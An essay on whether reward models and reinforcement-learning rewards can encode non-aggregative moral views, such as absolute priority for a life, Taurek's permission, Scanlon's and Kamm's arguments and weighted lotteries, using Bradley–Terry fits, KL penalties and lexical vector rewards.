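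Whether training imposes this arithmetic depends on what the developers score. A reward model that scores advice is scoring a piece of text, so it can give "attempt the rescue, although it will probably fail" any score, including one above every response that keeps the match on the air. That score doesn't have to be an average of the scores for success and failure.

Expected scores become unavoidable when developers let an AI agent act and then score the result, because training maximises the policy's average score. A type of attempt that succeeds four times in ten earns an average of 0.8.

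Even for advice, absolute priority would require the score to jump at every probability a prompt could mention. If any improvement in the engineer's chances outweighs all the viewers, then advice that gives him a 40.001% chance must score higher than advice that gives him 40% and also spares a billion viewers. The same must hold at 41%, at 41.5% and so on. The theorem about countable options guarantees that such scores exist, but training a network on examples at 40% and 41% gives no reason to expect further jumps between them.

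### Should any chance of saving a life come first?

Without the threshold, even the smallest chance of saving a life takes priority over every benefit to the viewers. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone who believes in absolute priority has to accept that. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) traces the long history of this objection to rights theories, contractualism and views that deny that harms add up.

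Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every way of extending absolute priority to uncertain cases has unacceptable implications. One way is to apply the priority whenever there is any chance that the higher consideration is at stake. Huemer's example is Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods makes up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Paying almost anybody to make art has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece, so all charitable money would have to go to art and none to the poor. Similarly, almost everything people do carries some risk to life, so a rule that puts lives first at any probability would let nothing else influence decisions.

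Someone could instead apply the priority only when the outcome is certain. Since almost nothing is certain, the priority would then almost never apply.

The remaining way is to set a probability threshold. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* describes a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether he is acting on purpose. Suppose that killing an innocent person is absolutely wrong, but that a rescuer may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%. Now suppose there are two such skiers on two slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The rescuer may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is $1 - 0.96^2$, or about 8%, so the rescuer may not shoot both. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if each of two acts is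 right whether or not one does the other, then doing both is right.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach answer the critics with ordinary expected utility theory. On the approach Smith credits to them, the ceiling is deliberate, not a failed attempt at lexical priority. No number of headaches outweighs a life when the outcomes are certain, but enough headaches can outweigh a sufficiently small risk to life.

This approach also satisfies Huemer's principle. If each of two acts raises the expected score whether or not the agent does the other, then doing both gives the highest expected score. Suppose that each of two plans spares thousands of viewers and carries a 40% risk of killing a different engineer. Either plan alone adds almost 1 to the expected score for the viewers and subtracts 0.8 for the risk to the engineer. Together the plans still add less than 1, because the viewers' ceiling covers both,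 but they subtract 1.6. So the agent may carry out either plan, but once it has carried out one, the other becomes wrong. The agent therefore has to remember what it has already done, but there is no paradox.

A ceiling also helps with tiny probabilities of astronomically good or bad outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions that expected utility may give these implausible weight. If the score for sparing viewers cannot exceed 1, a one-in-a-billion chance of sparing a googol of them adds at most a billionth of a point to the expected score.

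Smith instead keeps the priority absolute. The obvious method, giving a death a value of minus infinity, fails badly. Suppose a patient will die without treatment, and the doctor can choose between three drugs that have a 20% chance, a 1% chance and a minute chance of killing the patient. Any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so all three drugs have the same value and the doctor may choose any of them.

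Smith therefore gives each outcome a list of numbers, one for deaths and one for headaches, and compares the headaches only when the deaths tie. The doctor must then choose the safest drug. But this rule still forbids driving to a pharmacy to buy a friend painkillers, since the drive might kill somebody. To allow the drive, Smith lets people ignore some risks.

Deciding which risks to ignore is hard because the answer can depend on how outcomes are counted. Suppose someone may ignore any outcome with a probability below one in five million, and is picking a headache pill for a friend from a pile of ten million, ten of which are poisoned. The chance of picking a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in ten million, and the person may ignore them all. If each harmless pill also counts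 separately, the person may ignore every outcome.

Smith's solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would call for a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive in a sound car with a sober driver would need such an explanation, but picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some would not, however large the pile is. Smith acknowledges that a fairly probable outcome could turn out to be abnormal, and people would then be free to ignore it.

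The critics have not shown that absolute priority is incoherent. But every defence either adds something that a single expected score does not provide or gives up the priority when the risk is small. The version with a ceiling fits a reward model most easily, but the developer then has to decide how small a chance of saving a life must be before the viewers may outweigh it.

### Continuity and the reward hypothesis

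A 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows exactly what absolute priority conflicts with. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. Someone's preferences match the expected value of a single number assigned to each outcome if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, requires that mixing the same extra possibility into two lotteries leaves their order unchanged. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.

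The fourth axiom, continuity, is the one that matters here. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, there must be some probability $p$ at which

$$p\,A + (1-p)\,C \;\sim\; B$$

where $\sim$ means "is exactly as good as". Let A be an evening when nothing goes wrong, B an evening when one viewer's broadcast cuts out, and C an evening when the engineer dies. Continuity requires some risk of the engineer's death that is exactly as bad as one viewer's interruption. If the death counts as −2 and the interruption as −0.5, the risk is 25%, and if the death counts as −1,000,000, it is one in two million. Someone who gives the engineer's life absolute priority thinks that no such risk exists.

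People who drive to a pharmacy for painkillers behave as if continuity holds. Smith replies that it is not obvious that every defensible set of values must satisfy continuity, since many people think nobody should risk disaster for a minor benefit, however low the odds.

Reinforcement learning relies on a stronger assumption. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a total, with a reward that depends only on the latest step, can represent preferences over whole sequences of events exactly when those preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth. In its simplest form, which does not discount the future, the fifth axiom requires that adding a step to the start of a sequence makes the same difference whatever comes afterwards.

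The fifth axiom rules out more than it seems to, including Scanlon's newer view. Suppose the added step is one viewer missing fifteen minutes of the match. The axiom requires this loss to make the same difference on a quiet evening as on an evening when the engineer dies. But on Scanlon's newer view, the viewers' enjoyment is irrelevant when a man is in great pain.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that without such an axiom, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still gives every complete sequence of events a number. But the numbers for different sequences need not be related, and an agent may have to consult its whole past to decide what to do next. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) concludes that anyone who writes a goal as a reward of this kind forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether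 or not they suit it.

### Rewards with more than one number

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if preferences satisfy the other three axioms but not continuity, expected value still describes them, but each outcome needs a list of numbers, and the first number that differs decides the comparison. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to agents that act over many steps. They also identify a simple condition, which they call Safety First, under which two numbers are enough. Under this condition, there is one kind of unsafe outcome, and even the smallest chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe alternative.

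Under this condition an unsafe outcome has the value $(-1, 0)$ and a safe one has $(0, u)$, where $u$ measures everything else. Suppose that keeping the match on the air carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of the engineer's death and otherwise brings the viewers 10 million units of enjoyment. The expected value of keeping it on is $(-0.001,\ 9{,}990{,}000)$. Switching off the transmitter removes the risk but gives the viewers nothing, so its value is $(0, 0)$. The agent switches off the transmitter because $0$ is greater than $-0.001$, whatever the second numbers are.

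Developers could also try to keep the agent safe with a penalty or a constraint, and Shakerinava and colleagues compare both with the lexical approach. In their example, an agent has to reach a target, and the shortest path crosses a dangerous area. An agent that pays a fixed penalty per unit of risk cuts through part of the area, because the shorter path outweighs the penalty. An agent that must keep its risk below some limit above zero also cuts through part of it. The lexical agent goes all the way round. With lexical rewards, as with ordinary ones, a finite environment with suitable discounting always has a fixed, non-random policy that is best from every starting point. Constrained problems can lack such a policy and may require the agent to randomise.

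Shakerinava and colleagues add that when the environment is known and fixed, an ordinary single reward may be enough. Suppose any two available actions either carry the same risk of death or differ in that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and their other benefits never differ by more than 1. Giving a death a weight of −1,001 then produces the same choices as lexical priority. This no longer holds if the agent meets a smaller difference in risk. So a single number can reproduce absolute priority over a limited range of cases, but developers have to know that range in advance.

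In practice, lexical rewards have the opposite weakness. The second number matters only when the first numbers are exactly equal, and an AI system's estimates of risk almost never are. If a learned model puts the risk of one plan at 0.00012 and another at 0.00013, the agent has to take the first, even if the difference is noise and the second plan would benefit millions. Rounding the estimates would create ties, but it would also bring back a threshold and Huemer's objection to it. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexical rewards suit only goals that cannot be traded off, that such goals may be uncommon, and that training agents on these rewards remains difficult.

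### Adding up the steps of a task

Adding scores over time can aggregate harms to different people even when no individual score does. Suppose an AI agent manages a power network, receives a score after each step, and tries to maximize the total. A flicker in one household's lights scores −0.01 and giving an engineer a severe electric shock scores −5, so the shock is much worse than any one flicker. But if the agent must choose between causing 1,000 flickers, each in a different home, and shocking one engineer, it shocks the engineer, because the flickers total −10. It would do the same for any number of flickers above 500.

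Annotators might have compared only single steps and preferred every flicker to every shock, without ever judging that 1,000 flickers are worse than a severe shock. The trade-off comes from adding up the scores, which treats one harm to each of a thousand people exactly like a thousand harms to one person. Scanlon accepts adding up harms within one life, so he could accept this total if all the flickers happened to the same household, but that would not justify the same total across a thousand homes.

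Discounting, which shrinks later scores by a constant factor at each step, limits the total but does not fix the problem. With a factor of 0.99, the total penalty for endless flickers never exceeds 1, so a shock at the first step is always worse. But a shock that comes 200 steps later counts as only −0.67, while the 200 flickers before it count as −0.87. The agent would therefore choose to shock an engineer later rather than cause the 200 flickers. Whether many small harms outweigh a severe one then depends on when the harms occur, which has no bearing on anyone's claim.

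Developers can avoid the sum by giving the whole task one score at the end, which may have a ceiling or depend only on the worst harm to any one person. Bowling and colleagues note that such a score can always be divided among the steps by scoring each step according to how much it changes the value of everything so far. The step scores then depend on the agent's entire history. But if only the worst harm counts, the agent needs to remember just one number, the worst harm so far. Developers can add this number to what the agent observes and then use ordinary training methods. The first flicker scores −0.01, the next 999 score 0, and a shock brings the total to −5. Vector rewards also avoid the problem, because the flickers add up only in the second number, where no total can outweigh a shock.

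### What unanimous annotators teach a reward model

Suppose every annotator prefers the response that frees the engineer, whatever the number of viewers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, no finite score gap fits such data best, because widening the gap always lowers the average loss. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. In the 75–25 split, the 25 dissenters kept the best gap at 1.1.

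An infinite gap between two scores is a poor way to record an absolute priority, because the loss pushes a gap up without limit whenever annotators are unanimous, regardless of moral importance. Annotators may be just as unanimous, for example, that a correctly spelled answer is better than the same answer with a typing error.

In practice the gap stops growing, because developers may end training early or add regularisation, a term in the loss that penalises extreme values. Suppose the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the square of the gap. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the best gap for unanimous data is about 3.4, at which the model predicts that 97% of annotators will choose to free the engineer. The model then treats a rule without exceptions much like a preference that 3% of people reject. Making the penalty a hundred times weaker only raises the gap to about 7.2. Regularisation therefore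 turns a strict priority into a finite exchange rate that depends on $\lambda$, which developers usually choose to make predictions accurate.

The KL penalty can weaken the priority again when the policy trains on these scores. Suppose the starting model recommends waiting 99% of the time. With a gap of 3.4 and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy still recommends waiting more than three quarters of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it almost always recommends freeing the engineer. Without regularisation or early stopping, the gap would eventually grow too large for a KL penalty with any fixed $\beta$ to hold the policy near its starting point on this prompt. In direct preference optimisation, an unlimited gap likewise drives the probability of the rejected response towards zero.

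Unanimous labels also don't determine how a network scores cases that annotators never saw. If annotators always chose freeing the engineer over sparing up to 10,000 viewers, a network could fit their choices by scoring the rescue at 7 and adding 1 to the viewers' score for every tenfold increase in their number, so that ten viewers score 1 and 10,000 score 4. It would rank every labelled pair correctly, by at least 3 points. But 100 million viewers would score 8, and the policy would leave the engineer to die. Longer training on the same labels might double every score, which would widen the margin on every labelled pair but leave the crossover at ten million viewers.

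## Can a score say what to do when one life is set against five?

When everyone in danger stands to lose the same thing, someone who thinks a rescuer should save the greater number can score each option by how many lives it saves. Taurek's view is harder to score, because he thinks a rescuer may give a life-saving drug either to one person, David, or to five strangers. He would toss a coin, but as Muñoz points out in *Each Counts for One* (2024), he doesn't say that anyone has to.

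Taurek doesn't think that anything goes, however. The rescuer must save somebody, and she must not let a person die whom she could save at no cost to anyone else. Suppose the drug turns out to be enough for the five and a sixth stranger. Taurek's view then implies three judgments:

1. The rescuer may save David or the five.
2. The rescuer may save David or the six.
3. The rescuer must save the six rather than only five of them.

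### Why no score fits

The natural way to score two optional choices is to give them the same number. The first two judgments then give

$$r(\text{David}) = r(\text{five}) \quad\text{and}\quad r(\text{David}) = r(\text{six}), \quad\text{so}\quad r(\text{five}) = r(\text{six}).$$

But the third judgment requires $r(\text{six}) > r(\text{five})$, so no set of scores fits all three. Muñoz proved the same result in 2022 with groups of one and two, and concluded that Taurek has to give up the transitivity of "at least as good as".

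A developer could instead treat a choice as required only when the scores differ by at least 1, and as optional otherwise. This works for the three judgments if, for example, saving the five scores 0, saving David 0.6 and saving the six 1.2. But it fails if the drug is enough for a seventh stranger too. Saving seven is required over saving six, so it must score at least 2.2. David would then have to score less than 1 to stay optional against the five, and more than 1.2 to stay optional against the seven. Changing the scores doesn't help, because saving the seven must always score at least 2 more than saving the five, and no score for David can be less than 1 away from both.

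A reward model's score can depend on the prompt as well as the response, so the same rescue can get different scores when the alternatives differ. If one prompt offers David or the five, another David or the six, and a third the five or the six, the model can fit all three judgments. The proof applies when all the options appear in one prompt, or when the network gives a rescue the same score whatever the alternatives are.

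The philosopher Weyma Lübbe thinks Taurek can rank the options consistently even when they appear together. Saving only five when the drug could save six lets someone die needlessly, so Lübbe ranks it below saving David. Scores of 1 for David, 1 for the six and 0 for the five would then fit. Muñoz replies with a case where a drug can save up to three people who need a third of it each (Aaron, Alex and Alice), or up to two who need half each (Betty and Boris). Saving only Aaron, only Aaron and Alex, or only Betty lets somebody die needlessly, so Lübbe's reason for ranking one option below another doesn't distinguish these three. Taurek must treat saving Betty as level with each of the other two, although saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone. The proof then works as before. All three options are wrong, so a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response would never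 choose any of them, but the reward model still can't rank them as Taurek would.

In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka shows how much Taurek's view depends on which options are available. Suppose a drug can save any one of three people, or any two if it is mixed with a herb. On Taurek's view, saving only the first person is wrong, because the rescuer could save someone else as well, but saving the second and third together is permissible. If the only options are to save the first person alone or the other two together, both are permissible. Otsuka finds this surprising but consistent. A reward model could learn this pattern only by tracking which rescues are possible in each prompt.

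### What the Bradley–Terry fit does

Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of three comparisons. Annotators split 50–50 between David and the five, split 50–50 between David and the six, and always prefer the six to the five. Suppose also that the network gives each rescue one score on every prompt. If David scores 0, symmetry puts the six at some number $d$ and the five at $-d$. The best fit maximises

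$$\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d) + \log\sigma(2d).$$

Setting the derivative to zero and writing $u = e^d$ gives $u^3 - u^2 - u - 3 = 0$, so $u$ is about 2.13 and $d$ about 0.76. The model therefore predicts that 68% of annotators will choose the six over David, though only half did. It also predicts that 68% will choose David over the five and only 82% will choose the six over the five.

The number of people saved now affects the predictions, although no annotator compared David with a group on that basis. With a seventh stranger and equal numbers of all six possible comparisons, the predicted probability of preferring to save the seven over David rises to 78%. Training the policy widens these gaps. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.76 becomes odds of about 1,900 to 1 in favour of saving the six. The policy would favour David over the five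 by the same odds.

### What a tied label means

Preference datasets handle ties in several ways, and none of them preserves Taurek's permission. Many require annotators to choose one response. Meta did this when it trained Llama 2 in 2023, though annotators could mark their choice as only negligibly better or say they were unsure. Annotators who find both rescues permissible may then choose at random, which produces the 50–50 splits in the example. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response also produces an even split.

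Developers may also discard ties. This is worse for Taurek's view, because the only comparisons left are those in which the rescuer saves more people without making anyone worse off. A network trained on them could easily learn that saving more lives is always better.

A third approach gives ties their own probability. In Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, a tie is most likely when the scores are equal and less likely as the gap grows. This resembles the rule that either choice is allowed when the gap is small, but without a sharp cutoff. The model can fit David, the five and the six, but it fails when the data include the seven.

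These methods treat a tie as equality or something close to it, but a person who refuses to rank two options may not think they are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates a test for this with an example from Joseph Raz. Someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one. Many people think it would not, so the careers must be related in some other way.

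Philosophers disagree about what that relation is. Some think the careers are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation, such as "better" or "equally good", holds between them. Ruth Chang thinks they are comparable but on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On her view, for example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, but their work was too different for them to be equally creative. Others, including John Broome, think one of the three ordinary relations holds but it is indeterminate which, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald.

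Muñoz's 2024 paper suggests that Taurek should say people's lives are on a par. David's death and a stranger's death are bad in different ways, because each is a loss to a different person, so one cannot simply stand in for the other. The three judgments are then consistent, because a choice can be optional without the options being equal. But a single score can't express them, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Abel and colleagues make the general point that anyone who writes a goal as a reward has to assume that all its parts can be compared.

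Scoring each option with several numbers instead of one would solve the problem. In his 2022 paper, Muñoz gives each option one number per person, so that saving only Aaron is (1, 0) and saving only Betty is (0, 1). One option is better than another only if its number is higher for at least one person and lower for no one. This reproduces all three of Taurek's judgments, but it often leaves no single best option to use as a training target.

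A policy can nevertheless act as Taurek permits. If each rescue's score is the number of lives it saves, the policy always saves the six, and Taurek would not object. A reward model can also give its highest score to the advice "you may save either", since that advice is just another response. But the scores of the rescues themselves cannot represent that saving David would have been equally acceptable.

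### Making numbers count without adding

Most people who reject adding up different people's losses still want the rescuer to save the five. Two arguments are meant to show why she must, without relying on such a sum. Suppose she can save either Alice or both Bob and Carol, and anyone she doesn't save will die.

Scanlon's tie-breaking argument, from his 1998 book, runs as follows:

1. If only Alice were in danger, the rescuer would have to save her, so any acceptable principle must recognise a reason to save each person.
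2. If Alice and Bob are in danger and the rescuer can save only one, their reasons are equally strong and she may save either.
3. Now Carol joins Bob. A principle that still lets the rescuer save either side tells her to decide exactly as she would have done without Carol.
4. Carol can object that this principle does not give her life the same significance as the others.
5. Her presence must therefore break the tie, so the rescuer must save Bob and Carol.

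Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, reconsiders a related argument, often called the balancing argument. The rescuer sets Alice's interest against Bob's, and they balance. Nobody is left to balance Carol, so her interest decides the matter. When the choice is between David and five strangers, one stranger's interest balances David's and the other four are left unbalanced.

In *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, Doggett (2009) denies that Taurek's view ignores Carol. A rescuer who goes to Bob has to take Carol too, so Carol affects whom the rescuer must put in the boat. Muñoz adds that treating people equally doesn't require each person to be able to break a tie. He compares saving the greater number to majority voting and Taurek's view to a rule that requires unanimity. Both rules treat all voters alike, but one extra vote can settle a tie only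 under majority voting. Scanlon's fourth step therefore needs a further premise about how people should count, which Taurek can reject.

Doggett also finds the idea of balancing unclear. If it is a procedure for making decisions, it is pointless, because the rescuer already knows which group is larger. If Alice's and Bob's reasons cancel out completely, it is odd that there should be no reason to save Bob just because Carol is in danger too. On the remaining interpretation, Bob's and Carol's reasons combine to outweigh Alice's, which looks like adding.

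### Otsuka's objection

Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, had already objected that the argument covertly combines claims. Carol's claim only ties with Alice's when the two are compared alone, and it wins only because Bob's claim offsets Alice's. In the account of this objection in *Saving the Greatest Number* (Brooks 2002), Carol has to appeal to the difference that she and Bob make together, which is the appeal of a group. That is a serious problem for Scanlon's 1998 theory, which lets people object to a principle only on their own behalf.

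The philosopher Rahul Kumar replies that Bob and Carol do not pool their claims, and that Bob is simply lucky to be with Carol. This explains why Bob gets rescued, but not why Carol's claim should beat Alice's equally strong one.

Iwao Hirose accepts Otsuka's objection but thinks another of Kamm's arguments avoids it. In that argument, Alice's death and Bob's death are equally bad, and the deaths of Bob and Carol are worse than Bob's alone, so the deaths of Bob and Carol are worse than Alice's. This reverses the proof about David and the six, because Hirose keeps the premise that equally bad deaths are interchangeable and gives up Taurek's permission. Brooks objects that the rescuer cannot save Bob alone, so the comparison with Bob's death is irrelevant. Muñoz has a stronger reply, which is that if Alice's and Bob's deaths are on a par, one cannot replace the other in the comparison, and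 the conclusion does not follow.

Zhang (2024) offers a different defence in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*. A theory can require that every reason for a rule be an individual's reason and still allow the rule to count people, because each person might have a good reason of her own to want such a rule. This answers the charge that counting is inconsistent with justifying rules to individuals, but Zhang thinks Scanlon never showed what those individual reasons are. Scanlon later called his treatment of aggregation the least satisfactory part of his book.

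### Three views, one set of labels

Whether or not the arguments succeed, a score can represent their conclusions when everyone has the same amount at stake. Suppose a rescuer can save either $m$ people or $n$ others. Balancing cancels equal numbers and favours whichever side has people left. Tie-breaking favours the larger group and leaves equal groups tied. Adding up the losses compares $mL$ with $nL$, where $L$ is the loss of one life. All three favour the first group exactly when $m$ is greater than $n$, so they all fit a score that counts the people saved.

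An annotator who follows Scanlon, one who follows Kamm and one who adds up losses will therefore all label every comparison between one life and five the same way. A reward model can't learn to distinguish their views from these comparisons, however many are collected. The difference matters in other cases, because a model that has learned to add up lives may also add up headaches until they outweigh a life.

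Zhang notes that tie-breaking may differ from common opinion on how strong the case for saving the larger group is. Many people think the case grows with the group's size, but tie-breaking gives each member the same complaint whether the group has two people or a billion. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a case whose strength stays constant. If 90% of annotators preferred saving two lives to one, and 90% preferred saving three to two, the model would predict that 99% prefer saving three to one.

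Small extra benefits are harder to score than additional lives. In Doggett's example, a rescuer can save either Fred's life or both George's life and Helga's finger. Doggett thinks the rescuer may save Fred, and Kamm agrees. But if saving Fred is level both with saving George alone and with saving George and the finger, no score fits, because saving George and the finger is better than saving George alone. The case of David, the five and the six has the same pattern. So a single score can't fully express Kamm's view either, although it fits her verdicts about equal losses.

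Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, defend a similar verdict when the extra benefit is curing a sore throat. They argue that choosing on the basis of the sore throat would deprive someone of a fair chance of living, which no number of sore throats can outweigh. Doggett doubts that the balancing argument is compatible with such cases. If Carol's reason combines with Bob's, he sees no good explanation of why Helga's doesn't combine with George's.

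### Wu's test

*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* gives two judgments about money. We should give Alice $1,000 rather than give Carol $900, but we should give Bob and Carol $900 each rather than give Alice $1,000. Neither argument can explain both judgments, which suggests that both arguments are incomplete, though not necessarily wrong.

Tie-breaking cannot explain the second judgment, because Alice and Carol are not tied without Bob. Even if adding Bob merely changed a duty to help Alice into permission to help either side, he would already have made a difference.

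The balancing argument faces a dilemma. If $1,000 and $900 are close enough to balance, then Alice and Carol balance when only the two of them are involved, and we may help either, which contradicts the first judgment. If the amounts are not close enough, nobody balances anybody in the second choice, so the argument doesn't settle whom to help. Someone who doubts the judgments about money can use Wu's other example, in which one person gets health and dental insurance and the others get only health insurance. A score that adds up the money matches both judgments, since $1,000 beats $900 and $1,800 beats $1,000.

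The simplest rule that avoids adding, which is to help whoever stands to gain most, gives the wrong answer to the second choice. Otsuka shows that it can also produce a preference cycle. Suppose four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and there are three pills. One pill restores both arms to any of the first three people, and more pills do nothing further for them. The fourth person regains one limb per pill. The original plan gives one pill to each of the first three. Moving a pill from one of them to the fourth person restores one limb instead of two, so each move is worse under the rule. But after three moves the fourth person has regained three limbs, which is better under the rule than the original plan, where nobody regains more than two. These four preferences form a cycle, so no score can fit them all.

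*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* proposes a theory that avoids both problems. It has three principles:

- **Separateness:** the moral significance of what happens to different people does not sum.
- **No Multiplicity:** we cannot justify an action to several people by pointing to the same person's interests each time.
- **Minimax Complaint:** we should choose so that the strongest complaint anyone is left with is as weak as possible.

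If we give Alice $1,000, we can justify this to Bob by pointing to what Alice gains, but we cannot use her gain again to answer Carol, who is left with a complaint about losing $900. If we help Bob and Carol instead, we can point Alice to Bob, who gains nearly as much as she would have. That leaves her with only a weak complaint, perhaps $100 strong, so we should help the two. Similarly, if we save David instead of the five, we have no justification to give four of them for their deaths. If we save the five, we can answer David by pointing to one of them. The theory also protects the trapped engineer, because saving the engineer leaves no viewer with more than a weak complaint.

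Wu leaves the strength of complaints to intuition. If it is simply the difference between two people's stakes, the theory favours helping one person over even a hundred others when each of them would gain less than half as much. Many would find this hard to accept. For example, if the choice is between giving Alice $1,000 and giving a hundred other people $400 each, helping Alice leaves each of the others with a complaint of at most $400. Helping the others leaves Alice with a complaint of $600, so the theory favours Alice.

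On the same assumption, the theory also produces preference cycles of its own. Suppose there are three possible grants, each for a different group of three people:

| Grant | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000 | $1,200 | $400 |
| B | $1,700 | $1,400 | $500 |
| C | $1,800 | $1,100 | $700 |

If A is chosen over B, the strongest complaint is $200, from the person who would have received $1,400 under B. If B is chosen over A, the strongest complaint is $300, from the person who would have received $2,000 under A. So A beats B, and in the same way B beats C and C beats A. Each grant totals $3,600, so a sum would rank them equally. When all three grants are available, Minimax Complaint still permits at least one, but no fixed scores match its verdicts on the three pairs.

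### Which comparisons separate the views?

To find out which view annotators hold, a developer needs comparisons with unequal stakes and a label for "either option is permissible". The table gives each view's verdict on four choices, with Wu's complaints again measured as simple differences.

| Choice | Adding up | Taurek | Kamm's balancing | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One life, or five others | The five | Either | The five | The five |
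| One life, or another life and a cured sore throat | The life and the cure | Either | Either | The life and the cure |
| $1,000 for one person, or $900 each for two others | The two | Either | No clear verdict | The two |
| $1,000 for one person, or $400 each for three others | The three | Either | No clear verdict | The one |

The first choice separates Taurek from the rest, and the second separates Kamm from an aggregationist. In the second, Wu's theory favours the option that includes the cure, because saving the first person would leave the person with the sore throat with an unanswered complaint, however small. Only the last choice separates Wu from an aggregationist. It involves just four people, so it avoids the objection that nobody can picture the enormous numbers in cases like the engineer's.

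## Can a reward model favour a fair lottery?

Taurek said he would toss a coin between David and the five, but he didn't say that a rescuer has to. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, also read him as defending something weaker than a duty to give everyone an equal chance. Other philosophers think that fairness calls for a lottery, and that drawing lots is better than simply choosing either David or the five.

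### Which lottery?

John Broome gives the most influential account of why lotteries are fair. On this account, a person has a claim to a good when others owe it to her as a matter of fairness, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. David and the five strangers have equal claims to the drug, so if the rescuer can't save all six, the perfectly fair choice is to save nobody. Saunders (2009) explains in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases* that Broome accepts this but thinks the good of saving somebody gives the rescuer a reason to act anyway. A lottery then offers each person a "surrogate satisfaction" of her claim, because she gets an equal chance of the drug even though she can't get an equal share.

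Broome would give people unequal chances only if their claims differ in strength. Other philosophers would give larger groups better chances even when all the claims are equally strong. Under proportional chances, a procedure that Kamm discusses, each of the six starts with a one-in-six chance, and people whom the rescuer can save together pool their chances. Timmermann (2004), in *The individualist lottery*, gets the same result by drawing names. The rescuer draws one of the six names and must save that person. If that person is one of the five, she also saves the other four, since this makes David no worse off.

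| Rule | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Proportional chances | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Individualist lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Save the greater number | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The philosopher Iwao Hirose objects that any such lottery might save one person and let a million die. This objection is much stronger against the coin toss than against a proportional lottery. If the choice is between saving one person and saving $n$ others, a coin toss saves $(n-1)/2$ fewer people on average than choosing the larger group, or about half a million fewer when $n$ is a million. A proportional lottery saves on average only $(n-1)/(n+1)$ fewer, which is always less than one life.

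### Objections to weighting the chances

Hirose also asks why the five may pool their chances. Without pooling, the rescuer could give David a one-in-six chance, give the five a one-in-six chance between them, and otherwise save nobody. The drug would then usually go unused, and if she raised both chances equally until it was always used, she would be back to tossing a coin. With pooling, she could just as well draw the name of somebody *not* to save. Five times out of six the name would be one of the five, the other four would die too, and David would live.

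Saunders replies that these objections can't be combined, because the second relies on the pooling that the first rejects. In his lottery, the rescuer draws the names of people not to save, one at a time and without pooling, until she can save everyone who is left. David survives only if his name would come out last, a one-in-six chance. If his name comes out earlier, the rescuer can save all five others, including any whose names came out before his, since this leaves David no worse off. Saunders works this out for one person against two, and the same reasoning gives the five a five-in-six chance.

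Scanlon rejected weighted lotteries because he saw no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". Saunders takes this to assume that chance has already decided who is in which group. Suppose a ship carrying six people breaks up, leaving five together and one alone in the water, and each was equally likely to be the one alone. Beforehand, a policy of saving the larger group gives each person an 83% chance of rescue, while a proportional lottery gives each only 72%, so all six would prefer the policy. But a fisherman who always goes to sea alone never had a chance of being in the larger group, and Saunders thinks he may have a case for a lottery. Saunders concedes that even the fisherman might accept the policy if it also covered fires and scarce medicine, where he is no more likely than others to be in the smaller group.

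Saunders also uses Scanlon's tie-breaking argument against him. Suppose three people are in danger on one side and one on the other, and a second person joins the smaller side. If the rescuer always saves the larger group, the newcomer doesn't change the decision, but in a proportional lottery the newcomer raises the smaller side's chance of rescue from 25% to 40%. In *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, Adams disagrees that weighting shows more respect and argues that the most plausible weighted lottery also fails to treat each person with equal moral respect.

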